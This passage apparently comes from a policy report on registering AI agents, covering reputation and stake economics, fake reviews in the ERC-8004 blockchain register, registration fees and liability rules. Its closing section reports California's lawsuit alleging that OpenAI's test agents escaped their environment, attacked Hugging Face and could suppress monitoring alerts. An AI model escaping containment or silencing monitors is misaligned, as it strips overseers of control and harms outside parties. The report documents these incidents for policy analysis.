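Gatta and colleagues mostly assume that an agent earns a fee of 6 cents per dollar of business and that a thief can take 70 cents of that dollar. If *β* is 0.9, the future fees from staying honest are worth 60 cents today, less than the thief would take. A small agent still stays honest, because the reset cost (5% of the maximum business) is more than it would gain by stealing. Their formula implies that stealing starts to pay once the agent handles about 45% of the maximum business, even though the thief never rebuilds its record in this slow-moving case. If *β* is 0.95, the same fees are worth $1.20, and the operator stays honest at any size. Gatta and colleagues link *β* to how often clients arrive, which suggests that reputation restrains a busy agent better than one that gets an occasional large job.

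The same thing can happen in the earlier example. If the agent's income grows tenfold to $1,000 a day, the prospect of losing its record deters thefts of up to $30,001. But if customers who used to leave $2,000 in its care now leave $40,000, the agent has become more dangerous to use as its record has improved. Customers can reduce the danger by using escrow, which leaves the agent less to steal because a third party holds the payment until somebody has checked the work.

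A marketplace can punish a thief by lowering its ratings but leaving its long history in place, or by forcing it to start from nothing. Gatta and colleagues show that stealing becomes more attractive when an established agent keeps more of its reputation afterwards. In their simulations, a forced restart generally reduced the number of situations in which stealing was profitable. This favours revoking a dishonest agent's identity over lowering its ratings, as long as a new identity starts with no reputation.

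### What a stake does to honest operators

In the model, the stake is proportional to the business the agent handles. If each dollar of stake costs the operator 3 cents a period in lost earnings, then in the case above where large agents steal, the paper's formula gives a stake of about 8% of the business as enough to make honesty more profitable than theft for agents of every size. A stake this small is enough because the honest fees were already worth nearly as much as the theft.

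Stakes work less well when tying up money is expensive. If a dollar of stake costs more than 1 − *β* per period, a larger stake can bring an agent with a lot of business closer to stealing, because it reduces the value of honest work more than the gain from theft. In the slow-moving case, Gatta and colleagues show that this never makes an honest operator steal as long as holding the stake costs less than the fee. They leave larger stakes to later research.

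A stake can also make honest operators less careful. Gatta and colleagues prove that if an operator never steals, raising its stake can reduce the effort it puts into quality but never increase it. Better quality brings better ratings and more business, but more business requires a larger stake, so the operator keeps less of the reward. This is a serious drawback for AI agents, because careless design can cause harm even when nobody intends to steal. Gatta and colleagues advise setting the stake just high enough to prevent theft, and paying interest on it would also help.

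Someone also has to establish that the agent misbehaved before taking the bond, and that is harder for some tasks than others. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the draft standard for blockchain registers of agents, calls for security proportional to the value at risk, for tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis. In the standard's public discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, one participant argued against prescribing a particular bond because it would probably not suit the full range of uses.

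### Reviews in the ERC-8004 register

ERC-8004 provides a test of whether customers can rely on an agent's record, because it lets nearly anyone review an agent. An operator cannot review its own agent from the account that controls it, but it can open another account and post the review from there. Xiong and colleagues examined about 155,000 reviews posted up to 13 May 2026.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviews with neither payment proof nor a link to a task | Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | Reviewed agents left with no reviews once flagged ones are removed |
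|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 98.7% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 100% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 99.3% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A review without evidence may still be genuine, since the standard makes evidence optional. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents there typically use, and found that only 6.2% had. The others might have used free services or paid in some other way, but few were probably ordinary paying customers.

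Faking a reputation is also cheap. The register accepts almost any number as a score, and its built-in summary is a plain average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even if the register capped scores at 100, one perfect score would lift the typical reviewed agent above 90. Posting a review cost a median of about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. If customers trusted such averages, a thief could buy a good record for pennies and skip most of the 30 days without income in the earlier example. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money.

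### What shared funding can and cannot show

A new blockchain account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it the first coins. To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same account.

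This shows that the money came from a common source, but not that one person controls the accounts. Strangers who buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts may share a first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they do not mention excluding exchanges, and they give no error rate. The method can also miss Sybil identities, because a careful operator can fund each account from a different source. The true share of coordinated reviewers could be higher or lower than the share in the table. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns in one place, which is more accurate than the "coordinated Sybil behavior" in their abstract.

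Some of the flagged groups look automated, regardless of who controls them. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three-quarters of all reviews on that chain, and most of them gave a score of 70. In a separate analysis of accounts funded through smart contracts, the team found 80 accounts on Base that each gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of those accounts made no transactions afterward.

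Other results are harder to explain as operators buying praise. Removing bought praise should lower agents' scores. Among agents that had other reviews, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, but raised it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Some of the flagged reviewers may have been attacking rivals, or running scripts that scored every agent they could find.

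On Base, 770 reviews came with a declared proof of payment, and 669 of those proofs match payments that went through. Yet the method flagged 93% of the 770, the same share as among reviews with no evidence. Operators may have paid themselves through second accounts to make their reviews look genuine. Or the method may have wrongly flagged real customers, since nearly all of the matched payments passed through one escrow service whose users might share a source of funds. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof is no sign that a review is genuine, and recommend that the register check that the reviewer paid the agent, though this would not stop an operator from paying itself.

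### Ratings that fake accounts cannot easily inflate

A rating system can make self-payment less useful by giving more weight to people the buyer already trusts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built ratings from 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million. A provider's rating depends on chains of past payments that connect it to the buyer's own trusted network, so fake accounts that only pay each other add nothing. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the attacker the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending. This made manipulation about 23 times harder than under a standard method based on similarities between buyers. An attacker who could steal more than 20% of the buyers' spending would still profit.

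*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much honest agents can lose. Each agent has links to others it trusts, each worth a fixed amount, and a payment goes through only if chains of these links can cover it. Suppose honest agents have two links to a fraudster's accounts, each worth $10. They can lose at most $20, even if the fraudster creates more accounts and has them trust one another with $1,000 each. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, losses stayed within the limit. New providers still pay dues, in the form of a fee for their first link, which must come from a trusted founding member.

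Neither system requires knowing who anyone is, so both suit the blockchain registers, which held more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. But a thief can still keep what it has stolen and start again under a new identity. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's registrations on several blockchains. A penalty would then stay on the agent's record even after its owner removed the registration that incurred it, though the owner could still abandon the whole record.

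### What a legal person adds

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a verified human principal, so others can see when several agents belong to the same person. A register could then count all of one person's reviews as a single opinion, as Xiong and colleagues also suggest. Any new identity would inherit that person's existing record, so a thief could not escape it by returning under a new name.

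In the running example, an operator banned for good would lose all its future income from that market instead of 30 days' worth. If it had a year of work ahead, it would lose $36,500. If the customer also knows whom to sue, a court can order the operator to repay what it stole, and deterrence no longer depends on how much the agent earns. A lawsuit works only if the victim can prove the theft and the operator has money the court can seize.

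Honest newcomers also benefit, because once cheats cannot pose as newcomers, customers have less reason to mistrust new agents and the dues can shrink. Friedman and Resnick show that this does not require public names. In their scheme, an intermediary checks each applicant's identity and issues only one pseudonym per person for a given field of activity, such as online auctions. The intermediary signs the pseudonym without seeing it, which they compare to signing a letter through a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. It therefore knows that the applicant has a pseudonym, but not which one. In their game, such pseudonyms restore almost full cooperation without mistreating newcomers.

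An untraceable pseudonym keeps a thief from coming back but does not help the victim recover money. A traceable pseudonym like the one Hadfield and colleagues describe would be safer for agents that handle large sums.

A rule of one identity each is also easier to apply to people than to companies, because a person can own several companies and a thief can become a newcomer again by setting up another. Tying an agent to a company therefore adds little protection beyond the cost and delay of forming a new one, unless the identity provider also records who controls the company.

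## What should registration cost, and who should pay?

A register that ties agents to legal persons needs staff to check whether a company exists, who controls it and whether anyone there answers complaints. It therefore needs a steady income, and how it raises that money affects who registers.

The register's keeper wants to cover its costs, make mass fake registration expensive and avoid driving away honest small operators, but no single fee achieves all three aims. Suppose, with invented figures, that the register costs $5 million a year and 50,000 operators would join if it were free. A $100 fee would cover the cost if they all paid, but a hobbyist who expects to gain $30 from registering would stay away, so everyone else would have to pay more. The fee also wouldn't stop a fraudster who makes $150 from each fake operator. A $160 fee would stop the fraudster but drive away more small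 firms, and a $20 fee would keep more hobbyists but raise at most $1 million.

The fee may also be a small part of what registration costs an operator. In the earlier example, registering and monitoring the shopping agent cost its operator $1,000 a year and left the operator $700 worse off. If $100 of that cost were the register's fee, abolishing the fee would still leave the operator $600 worse off.

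### Ways to charge

| Charge | Who pays | What it encourages | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fee | Operator, on joining | Keeping the same identity | Brings in nothing for later updates |
| Renewal fee | Operator, every year | Closing unused entries | Working agents drop out when operators don't renew |
| Fee per agent | Operator, for each agent | Registering few agents | Operators run many agents under one ID |
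| Fee per operator | Operator, once for all its agents | Putting all agents under one name | A hobbyist pays as much as a large company |
| Fee per lookup | Shops and other relying parties | Keeping records good enough to sell | Shops check less often |
| Refundable deposit | Operator, which gets it back if its agent behaves | Honest behaviour | Small operators may not have the money |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Registration by operators who couldn't pay | Fakes are free too |
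| Discount for good practice | Register's keeper, or operators who pay full price | Whatever the keeper checks | Operators do only what the discount requires |

A one-off fee suits the first identity check, which is expensive but happens only once. The work of keeping an entry current is better covered by a renewal fee, since renewal also regularly prompts the operator to correct its details. Company identifiers already work this way, but holders may let them lapse, and operators could do the same with agent registrations.

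Entry fees help against schemes that need thousands of cheap identities, such as fake reviews. They do little to prevent a single large theft, which a deposit, or stake, deters better.

Charging for lookups can make the deadlock between operators and shops worse. The shop in the earlier example spent $2,000 a year on checking agents and would have saved $8,000 if every agent identified itself, so it broke even when a quarter of agents did so. Suppose the register charged one cent per lookup and the shop would make 500,000 lookups a year if every agent had an ID. The most it could save, after lookup fees, would fall from $8,000 to $3,000, and it would break even only when two-thirds of agents identified themselves. At a tenth of a cent per lookup, it would break even at about 27%. The shop could reduce its fees by storing each answer for a day, but it might then accept an agent for hours after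 the agent was revoked.

The case for public funding is that much of the benefit goes to people who never deal with the register. In the example, the shopping agent's registration saved everyone else $5,000 a year. If taxpayers covered the operator's $700 shortfall, the public would still be $4,300 better off. But a free register would need some other limit on fake entries.

### Charging per agent or per operator

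With a fee of $1 per agent, an honest operator that starts 10,000 short-lived agents a day would pay $3.65 million a year, while a fraudster who needs 10,000 fake identities once would pay $10,000. The operator could save money by giving all its agents the same ID, but then nobody could tell from a log which agent had acted.

Now suppose that the register charges $100 per operator and lets each operator register as many agents as it likes.

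| Illustrative case | $1 per agent | $100 per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Honest company, 10,000 new agents a day for a year | $3.65 million | $100 |
| Hobbyist with one agent | $1 | $100 |
| Fraudster with 10,000 agents under one name | $10,000 | $100 |
| Fraudster posing as 10,000 operators | $10,000 | $1 million |

The third row is cheap for the fraudster, but a shop that catches one of the 10,000 agents can block them all because they share an operator. Making the agents appear to belong to unrelated operators would cost the fraudster $1 million. This deterrent works only if the register can detect when one person controls several companies.

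The hobbyist does worse under the operator fee. The register could waive the fee for anyone with a few agents, but the fraudster could then pose as 10,000 hobbyists and pay nothing. The waiver would be safer if the register checked each applicant's identity first, or if shops placed lower limits on agents registered for free.

A charge per product makes sense where a certification body has to test each product. There should be no extra charge for each running instance, because the operator's own software can issue instances short-lived credentials under the operator's entry, which takes a little computing and no staff time.

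### Free certificates and paid domain names

Let's Encrypt is the best-known example in favor of free registration. Website owners used to buy certificates from commercial issuers and install them by hand. Let's Encrypt, which is funded by donations and sponsorship, gives certificates away and lets software request, install and renew them. Because renewal is automatic, the certificates can expire after a few months without anyone having to replace them by hand.

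A certificate authority can afford to issue free HTTPS certificates when its software checks only that the applicant controls the web address, not who the applicant is. An agent's signing key could be free for the same reason. Checking the company behind the agent is harder to automate and would still need funding. Browser warnings also helped HTTPS spread, so free certificates alone might have achieved less.

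A chain of fees funds the domain name system. The person registering a name (the registrant) pays a retailer called a registrar, such as GoDaddy. The registrar pays the registry that keeps the master list, which is Verisign for names ending in .com. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, collects a small charge on registrations in .com and similar endings. Registries for country endings set their own prices. *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards* (Wullink, 2019) gives a wholesale price of €3.40 a year for names ending in .nl, the Dutch ending, and the registrar adds its margin to that.

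Everyone in the chain earns more as the number of names grows, so the register can afford its upkeep, but they have little reason to turn away a suspicious customer. A fraudster could buy 10,000 .nl names for €34,000 at the wholesale price. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's identifier is a web address, so an operator that wants a new identity needs only one new name. Some hosting companies give addresses away, so an operator can avoid even that small charge.

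### Discounts for signed domain names

The Dutch and Swedish domain registries have tried paying to get domain owners to adopt DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the domain name system, the internet's address book. With DNSSEC, a domain's operator signs its entries so that a computer looking up the address can detect a forgery. Signing takes work and mostly protects other people, much like identifying an agent.

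SIDN, the .nl registry, offered registrars a discount for each domain correctly signed with DNSSEC. *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, puts the discount at €0.28 a year per domain, or about 8% of the 2019 wholesale price. A firm with ten domains would save only €2.80 a year, but a firm with 300,000 would save €84,000.

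Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (2018) studied what the discounts achieved in *Economic incentives on DNSSEC deployment*. Van Rijswijk-Deij (2018) presented their results for July 2017 to a domain industry meeting in *DNSSEC Operational Practices*. The results separate the large operators, which together run about 80% of domains, from the small ones that run the rest.

| Domain ending | Discount scheme | All domains signed | Large operators' domains signed | Small operators' domains signed |
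|---|---|---|---|---|
| .nl | Yes | 52.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| .se | Yes | 51.2% | 62.7% | 4.8% |
| .com | No | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| .org | No | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The contrast between .nl and .com could have other causes. SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* points out that the Dutch and Swedish registries also helped to develop DNSSEC and its software. The gap between large and small operators is better evidence that the discount worked, because it appears only where registries offered a discount. Small Dutch operators could use the same software but had little to gain from the discount, and few of them signed.

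Adoption therefore depended on a few companies. In the Netherlands, 14 operators accounted for over 80% of signed domains, and in Sweden three did. This made the scheme easy to run, but it also meant the discount hardly reached anyone else. About 52% of .nl domains were signed in mid-2017. SIDN's *Registrar Scorecard yields great results* reports that the share had passed 53% by the end of 2018, and its *New incentives for security standards DNSSEC and DANE* gives a share of only 54%.

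At 28 cents each, the 2.8 million .nl domains signed in July 2017 would have cost SIDN about €790,000 a year. Its incentives for all standards totalled more than €1.5 million in 2018.

A discount may not have to be permanent. Norway's registry gave 10% off for domains that stayed signed for a whole year, mainly during the first two years, with a last bonus in December 2017. By late 2018, 58% of Norwegian domains were signed. One likely reason is that signing costs little to continue once a company has automated it. But the registry also trained registrars, gave them free software and let them sign domains without asking each customer, so the discount wasn't the only cause. Ten registrars held 98.4% of the signed names.

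### Operators did what the discount required

To keep a signed domain secure, its operator has to replace the signing key regularly, because anyone who steals or cracks the key can forge entries until it is replaced. The US standards agency NIST recommended replacing the most common kind of key within 90 days, but operators could earn the discount without doing so.

In .nl, only 8% of the signed domains run by large operators met the recommendation, compared with 39% of those run by small operators. In .se, the figures were 6% and 43%. Over 90% of the domains that fell short kept the same key throughout the study, which covered nearly 18 months for .nl and 14 for .se.

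The large operators did better on other measures. All their domains used day-to-day signing keys of an acceptable length, and in Sweden they chose recommended algorithms more often than small operators did. They mostly got one-off decisions right but neglected repeated work such as replacing keys. Le and colleagues attribute this to key replacement being complicated, risking breaking something and earning no money.

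The comparison doesn't prove that the discount made anyone careless. The few small operators that signed without much financial reward probably cared about security already, which would explain why they replaced their keys more often. Even with an old key, a signed domain is usually better protected than an unsigned one.

The same companies' conduct elsewhere is more damaging. Several large Dutch and Swedish operators also signed their customers' .com, .net and .org domains, where they earned no discount. In about half of those cases, they left out the record that connects the domain's key to the level above it. Nobody can verify the signatures without that record, so the signing was useless. Van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues suspect that the companies left the work unfinished because nobody was paying them to complete it.

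In a presentation, SIDN's research arm had listed "Money might outweigh quality" among the threats to the scheme (SIDN Labs, 2016).

The scheme also paid only for signing, but a signature doesn't protect people unless somebody checks it. In 2018 one in five Dutch internet access providers supported DNSSEC, according to APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018). The telecoms company KPN later switched on checking for all its customers, which SIDN estimated covered 30% to 40% of Dutch internet users.

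If a register gave a discount for having a signing key, it would probably get many signing keys and little else. The discount should reward work that has to be repeated, such as replacing keys, updating the entry when the agent gets a new model, and answering an occasional test complaint. This work is harder to check than whether an agent has a key, so the register would have to spend more on inspection. A small discount is also unlikely to persuade small operators. Someone with one agent and a $100 fee would save $8 a year at the Dutch rate, and would benefit more from a platform that does the work for them.

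### What agent identity costs now

**Blockchain registers.** An operator pays a network fee to register an agent under ERC-8004. The earlier figures for posting a review, a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum, are a rough guide to how low these fees can be, although registration may cost more because it stores more data. The fee goes towards running the blockchain and doesn't pay anyone to check entries. It has also been too low to keep out the empty placeholders that make up most of the registers.

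**Company identity systems.** Microsoft sells Entra, which companies use to control which employees and programs can reach their data. Its Agent ID feature gives each of a company's agents an identity. In May 2026, Microsoft required a paid licence for the people using Agent ID, but by June it was offering the feature to every Entra customer. Access policies, which decide when an agent may sign in, still needed a paid plan, and by August they needed a separate product, Agent 365, according to *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

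According to the *Agent 365 licensing guide* by Redress Compliance, a licensing consultancy, Microsoft's Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month, but every customer gets agent identities, a list of the company's agents and some basic controls at no extra cost. Microsoft has therefore made registration nearly free and charges for much of the control that comes after it. A company that takes only the free part will know which agents it has but will have fewer ways to restrict them.

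Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) explains that agents need no licence of their own because each is covered by the licence of a person connected with it, such as its user or owner. A firm with 200 licensed employees would pay $36,000 a year whether it ran ten agents or 10,000. Microsoft also sells a premium identity service for ordinary programs, which SAMexpert, another consultancy, lists at $3 per program per month. If Microsoft charged for agents that way, 10,000 permanent ones would cost $360,000 a year. Charging per user is cheaper once a firm has more than five agents per licensed employee, and it gives the firm no reason to leave agents unregistered.

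**Public agent registers.** Kipple Labs, a small vendor, advertises a register called AXIS that charges per agent. An operator that proves it controls a domain name gets three agents free, then pays $1 per agent per year, with lower prices above 20 agents. Verifying a business costs a separate one-time fee. A hobbyist can afford these prices, and the one-time fee matches the one-time cost of an identity check. But if every short-lived agent needed its own entry, a large operator would owe the $3.65 million from the earlier example, minus any volume discount it could negotiate.

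### A proposal for free identities and paid names

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes that an agent's basic identity always be free. It is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not endorsed it, and Drake runs 1id.com, a company that registers agents. The design copies the domain name system. Competing registrars enrol agents, and a single registry keeps the master record.

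The income would come from handles, the readable names that operators can add to each agent's free identifier, which is made of meaningless characters. The April 2026 version let registrars charge more for short or desirable handles, so that, as Drake puts it, cost is never a barrier "to identity -- only to vanity naming". It also required each registrar to hold a bond or insurance to cover the cost of closing down. The October version still treats handles as a commercial product but leaves prices and funding to a future governing body. If a handle infringes somebody's rights, the registry retires it permanently rather than giving it to the complainant, so nobody can profit by registering a famous name and selling it.

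A hardware requirement, rather than a fee, limits fake identities. At the two highest levels of assurance, each identity needs its own physical security chip or token, which can never support a second identity. An honest operator may already own a computer with such a chip and pay nothing more. A fraudster who wanted 10,000 identities would need 10,000 chips or tokens, which would cost $250,000 at an illustrative $25 each. This comes closer than a flat fee to deterring mass registration without burdening small operators.

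Many agents run on rented cloud servers, however, where the provider can create virtual chips at will. Drake puts these at a lower level that doesn't guarantee scarcity. The lowest level requires only software, and the April version recommended limiting it to 20 registrations per hour from each internet address. A fraudster with 100 addresses could still create 48,000 identities a day, so shops would have to treat that level with suspicion. Even the highest levels depend on honest registrars, because the registry can't detect a registrar that invents hardware evidence, as Drake concedes.

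It is also unclear whether handles would bring in enough money. Domain names sell partly because people have to remember and type them, but software can look up an agent just as well by a string of meaningless characters. In April, 1id.com was selling handles but had only a little over 20 test identities.

Drake keeps the basic identity cheap partly by leaving out the most expensive check, which is verifying the operator. The registry's record contains no contact details for the operator, and registrars may choose not to collect any. A shop could recognise a returning agent and refuse it, but a customer the agent had cheated might have nobody to sue. Registrars could sell operator checks as an optional extra that honest firms might buy, but fraudsters would decline them.

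## How do liability rules affect the decision to register?

Registration makes it easier for a customer cheated by an agent to find the operator and sue. It usually doesn't increase what the operator owes its victims, but it makes the operator more likely to have to pay. How much that matters depends first on what a victim has to prove.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If the price-comparison firm tested its agent, capped its spending and answered complaints promptly, it may owe nothing for damage the agent still causes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), argued that the threat of having to pay gives companies a direct reason to invest in testing and monitoring.

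Under strict liability, a party must pay for the harm it causes even if it took care. For example, a demolition company that uses explosives must pay for a neighbour's cracked walls, but the neighbour still has to show that the blast cracked them.

Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective goods. It is often strict, but the victim must prove the defect. The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025), known as the AI LEAD Act, would make AI developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings. They would also be liable for harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if they had taken every possible care. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of exactly what went wrong, which would help victims when even an agent's developers can't explain what happened.

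Registration adds most to an operator's legal risk under strict liability, because victims only have to identify the operator and show that its agent caused the harm. Under negligence, they must also prove that the operator was careless. Being easy to identify is therefore less risky for the operator, but its records matter more as evidence of whether it took care.

### Whom a victim could sue

Suppose the shopping agent finds a stranger's leaked password, logs in to the stranger's account at a shop and orders running shoes with the saved card. The stranger might sue the developer for building an agent that uses stolen passwords, or the operator for letting it run without checks. The stranger might also sue the customer, if the customer told the agent to get the shoes by any means, or the shop, if it skipped its usual checks on a login from an unfamiliar place.

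California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted by AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. They may still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and they may argue that others were at fault.

The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy argument, but it cited Air Canada's attempt. After its chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after his trip, the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

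Courts can divide liability only among people they can identify. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary home assistant that creates 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs "thin identity", a link from each of an agent's actions to a human, much as banks must know who their customers are.

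The AI LEAD Act would put most of the liability on developers. An operator would be liable for harm caused by a defective agent only if it had substantially modified the agent or deliberately misused it. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts, the victim could sue the operator, which would have to try to recover the money from the developer. An operator would therefore want a developer that it could find and that could pay, even if the operator itself would rather stay anonymous.

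Companies also use contracts to shift losses. JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The AI LEAD Act would void terms that unreasonably limit a developer's or operator's liability under the act.

### What being traceable costs an operator

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $100,000 of harm, and that the operator pays in full if the victim traces the harm to the operator. If victims succeed 20% of the time when the operator is unregistered and 80% of the time when it is registered, the operator's expected payment is $200 a year without registration and $800 with it. Registration therefore raises the operator's expected costs by $600 a year, before any registration fee.

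Society doesn't lose the extra $600 a registered operator pays, because it goes to people the agent has harmed. The prospect of paying it also makes operators more careful. A safeguard that costs $500 a year and prevents the harm entirely is worth having, since the harm averages $1,000 a year. A registered operator would buy it to avoid paying $800, but an unregistered operator would not spend $500 to avoid paying $200.

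Registration costs the operators of safe agents less. If an agent had only a 0.1% chance of doing the same harm, registering it would add $60 a year to its operator's expected payments. These operators might therefore register first, and shops might then treat a missing ID as a warning sign.

The law could remove the difference in expected damages by making unregistered operators pay a multiple of the harm. The multiplier should equal the chance of tracing a registered operator divided by the chance of tracing an unregistered one, which here is 80% divided by 20%, or four. For a $1,000 harm, unregistered operators would then expect to pay 20% of $4,000, or $800, the same as registered ones. To offset a $100 registration fee as well, the multiplier would have to be 4.5.

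The $600 is the added liability, *e*, in the decision rule for identifying an agent. Identification is profitable if more than 21% of services reward it, with everything else at its base-case value. Quadruple damages would reduce *e* to zero and the threshold to 15%.

To set the multiplier, legislators would need to know how often victims fail to trace an operator, but many of those failures never reach a court. If victims actually traced only 5% of unregistered operators, the multiplier would have to be 16. With quadruple damages, unregistered operators would then pay $200 on average, still $600 less than if they registered. A large multiplier would also be harsh on a hobbyist who had never heard of the register.

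### Operators that cannot pay

Multiplied damages deter only operators that can pay them. The table applies the same invented figures to operators with different amounts of money.

| What the operator owns | Expected payment if registered | Expected payment if unregistered | Unregistered, with quadruple damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 or more | $800 | $200 | $800 |
| $250,000 | $800 | $200 | $500 |
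| $100,000 | $800 | $200 | $200 |
| $20,000 | $160 | $40 | $40 |

An operator that owns $100,000 loses all of it whether the court orders it to pay for the harm once or four times over, so the multiplier has no effect on it. Poor operators also have less reason to take care. The operator with $20,000 would not buy the $500 safeguard even if it were registered, because the safeguard would save it only $160.

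A rich operator can limit how much it would have to pay victims by putting each agent in a separate company that owns, for example, $20,000. A victim could normally collect only from the company that ran the agent.

Victims can sometimes sue the people behind a company. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Personal liability of this kind requires proof of what an individual did, which is harder to get when the operator is anonymous. A stake or compulsory insurance would instead secure money for compensation before any harm occurred.

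Even the biggest developers might be unable to pay for very large harms. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four nonprofits sue five AI companies, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover.

### When logs become evidence

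Registration makes an operator easier to find, and monitoring can make it easier to prove that the operator was negligent. Negligence depends on what the operator knew or should have known. Suppose the shopping agent's monitoring software raised 40 alerts about leaked passwords before the theft, and nobody at the firm read them. The victim could show a court those dated alerts as evidence that the firm should have foreseen the problem, which would be harder to prove if the firm had no monitoring software.

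A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the firm to monitor less. The next table, which again uses invented figures, shows when that advice would save money if victims trace the operator 80% of the time.

| What the operator does | Yearly chance of $100,000 harm | Chance that the victim proves fault | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no logs | 1% | 30% | $240 |
| Keeps logs but ignores many alerts | 0.5% | 70% | $280 |
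| Keeps logs and acts on nearly all alerts | 0.2% | 20% | $32 |
| Keeps no logs, and the court holds that against it | 1% | 90% | $720 |

An operator that ignores many alerts pays $40 more than one that keeps no logs, even though monitoring has halved the harm. An operator that acts on its alerts pays far less, partly because it can use its logs to show that it took care. It can also use them to clear itself when an impostor has used its agent's name. The operators that gain most from keeping no logs are therefore those that expect to neglect the alerts, and their agents most need monitoring.

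Avoiding knowledge to avoid blame is known as wilful blindness. If people suspected the truth and took steps not to confirm it, courts often treat them as if they had known. But a firm that never bought monitoring software may not fit that description, and a victim would struggle to prove why the firm didn't buy it.

A duty to inquire would avoid the question of motive. The law could require monitoring in proportion to what an agent can do, so that keeping no logs for an agent with access to payments would itself count as careless. Legislators would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, since a hobbyist can't watch an agent as closely as a bank can.

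A court can also assume that missing logs would have supported the victim, which lawyers call an adverse inference. Courts commonly draw one when a party has destroyed evidence that it should have kept. For courts to extend this inference to logs that never existed, the law has to require operators to record logs and keep them for long enough. Under the AI LEAD Act, victims could sue up to four years after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. An operator that deleted its logs after a year could have no evidence left that it had been careful.

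Some operators would still hide what they found, so the law could also protect those that report problems. US pilots can avoid a penalty for certain unintentional violations if they report them within ten days. A similar rule for agents could reduce fines for operators that report an incident promptly, or stop victims from using the report itself as proof of fault. This protection should not cover the underlying logs, because an operator could then keep damaging evidence out of court by reporting it first.

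### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, based partly on what the company knew and what it missed. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, yet removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about how strictly it controlled such tests.

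Smalley (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state's claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. The emphasis on foreseeability fits California law because section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy but lets it argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The complaint includes the company's report to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's reports that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

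But Bonta also holds OpenAI's ignorance against it. The state alleges that, weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, which Bonta treats as evidence of poor monitoring. Withholding records has not protected the company either. The state had been investigating since the summer and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta now complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

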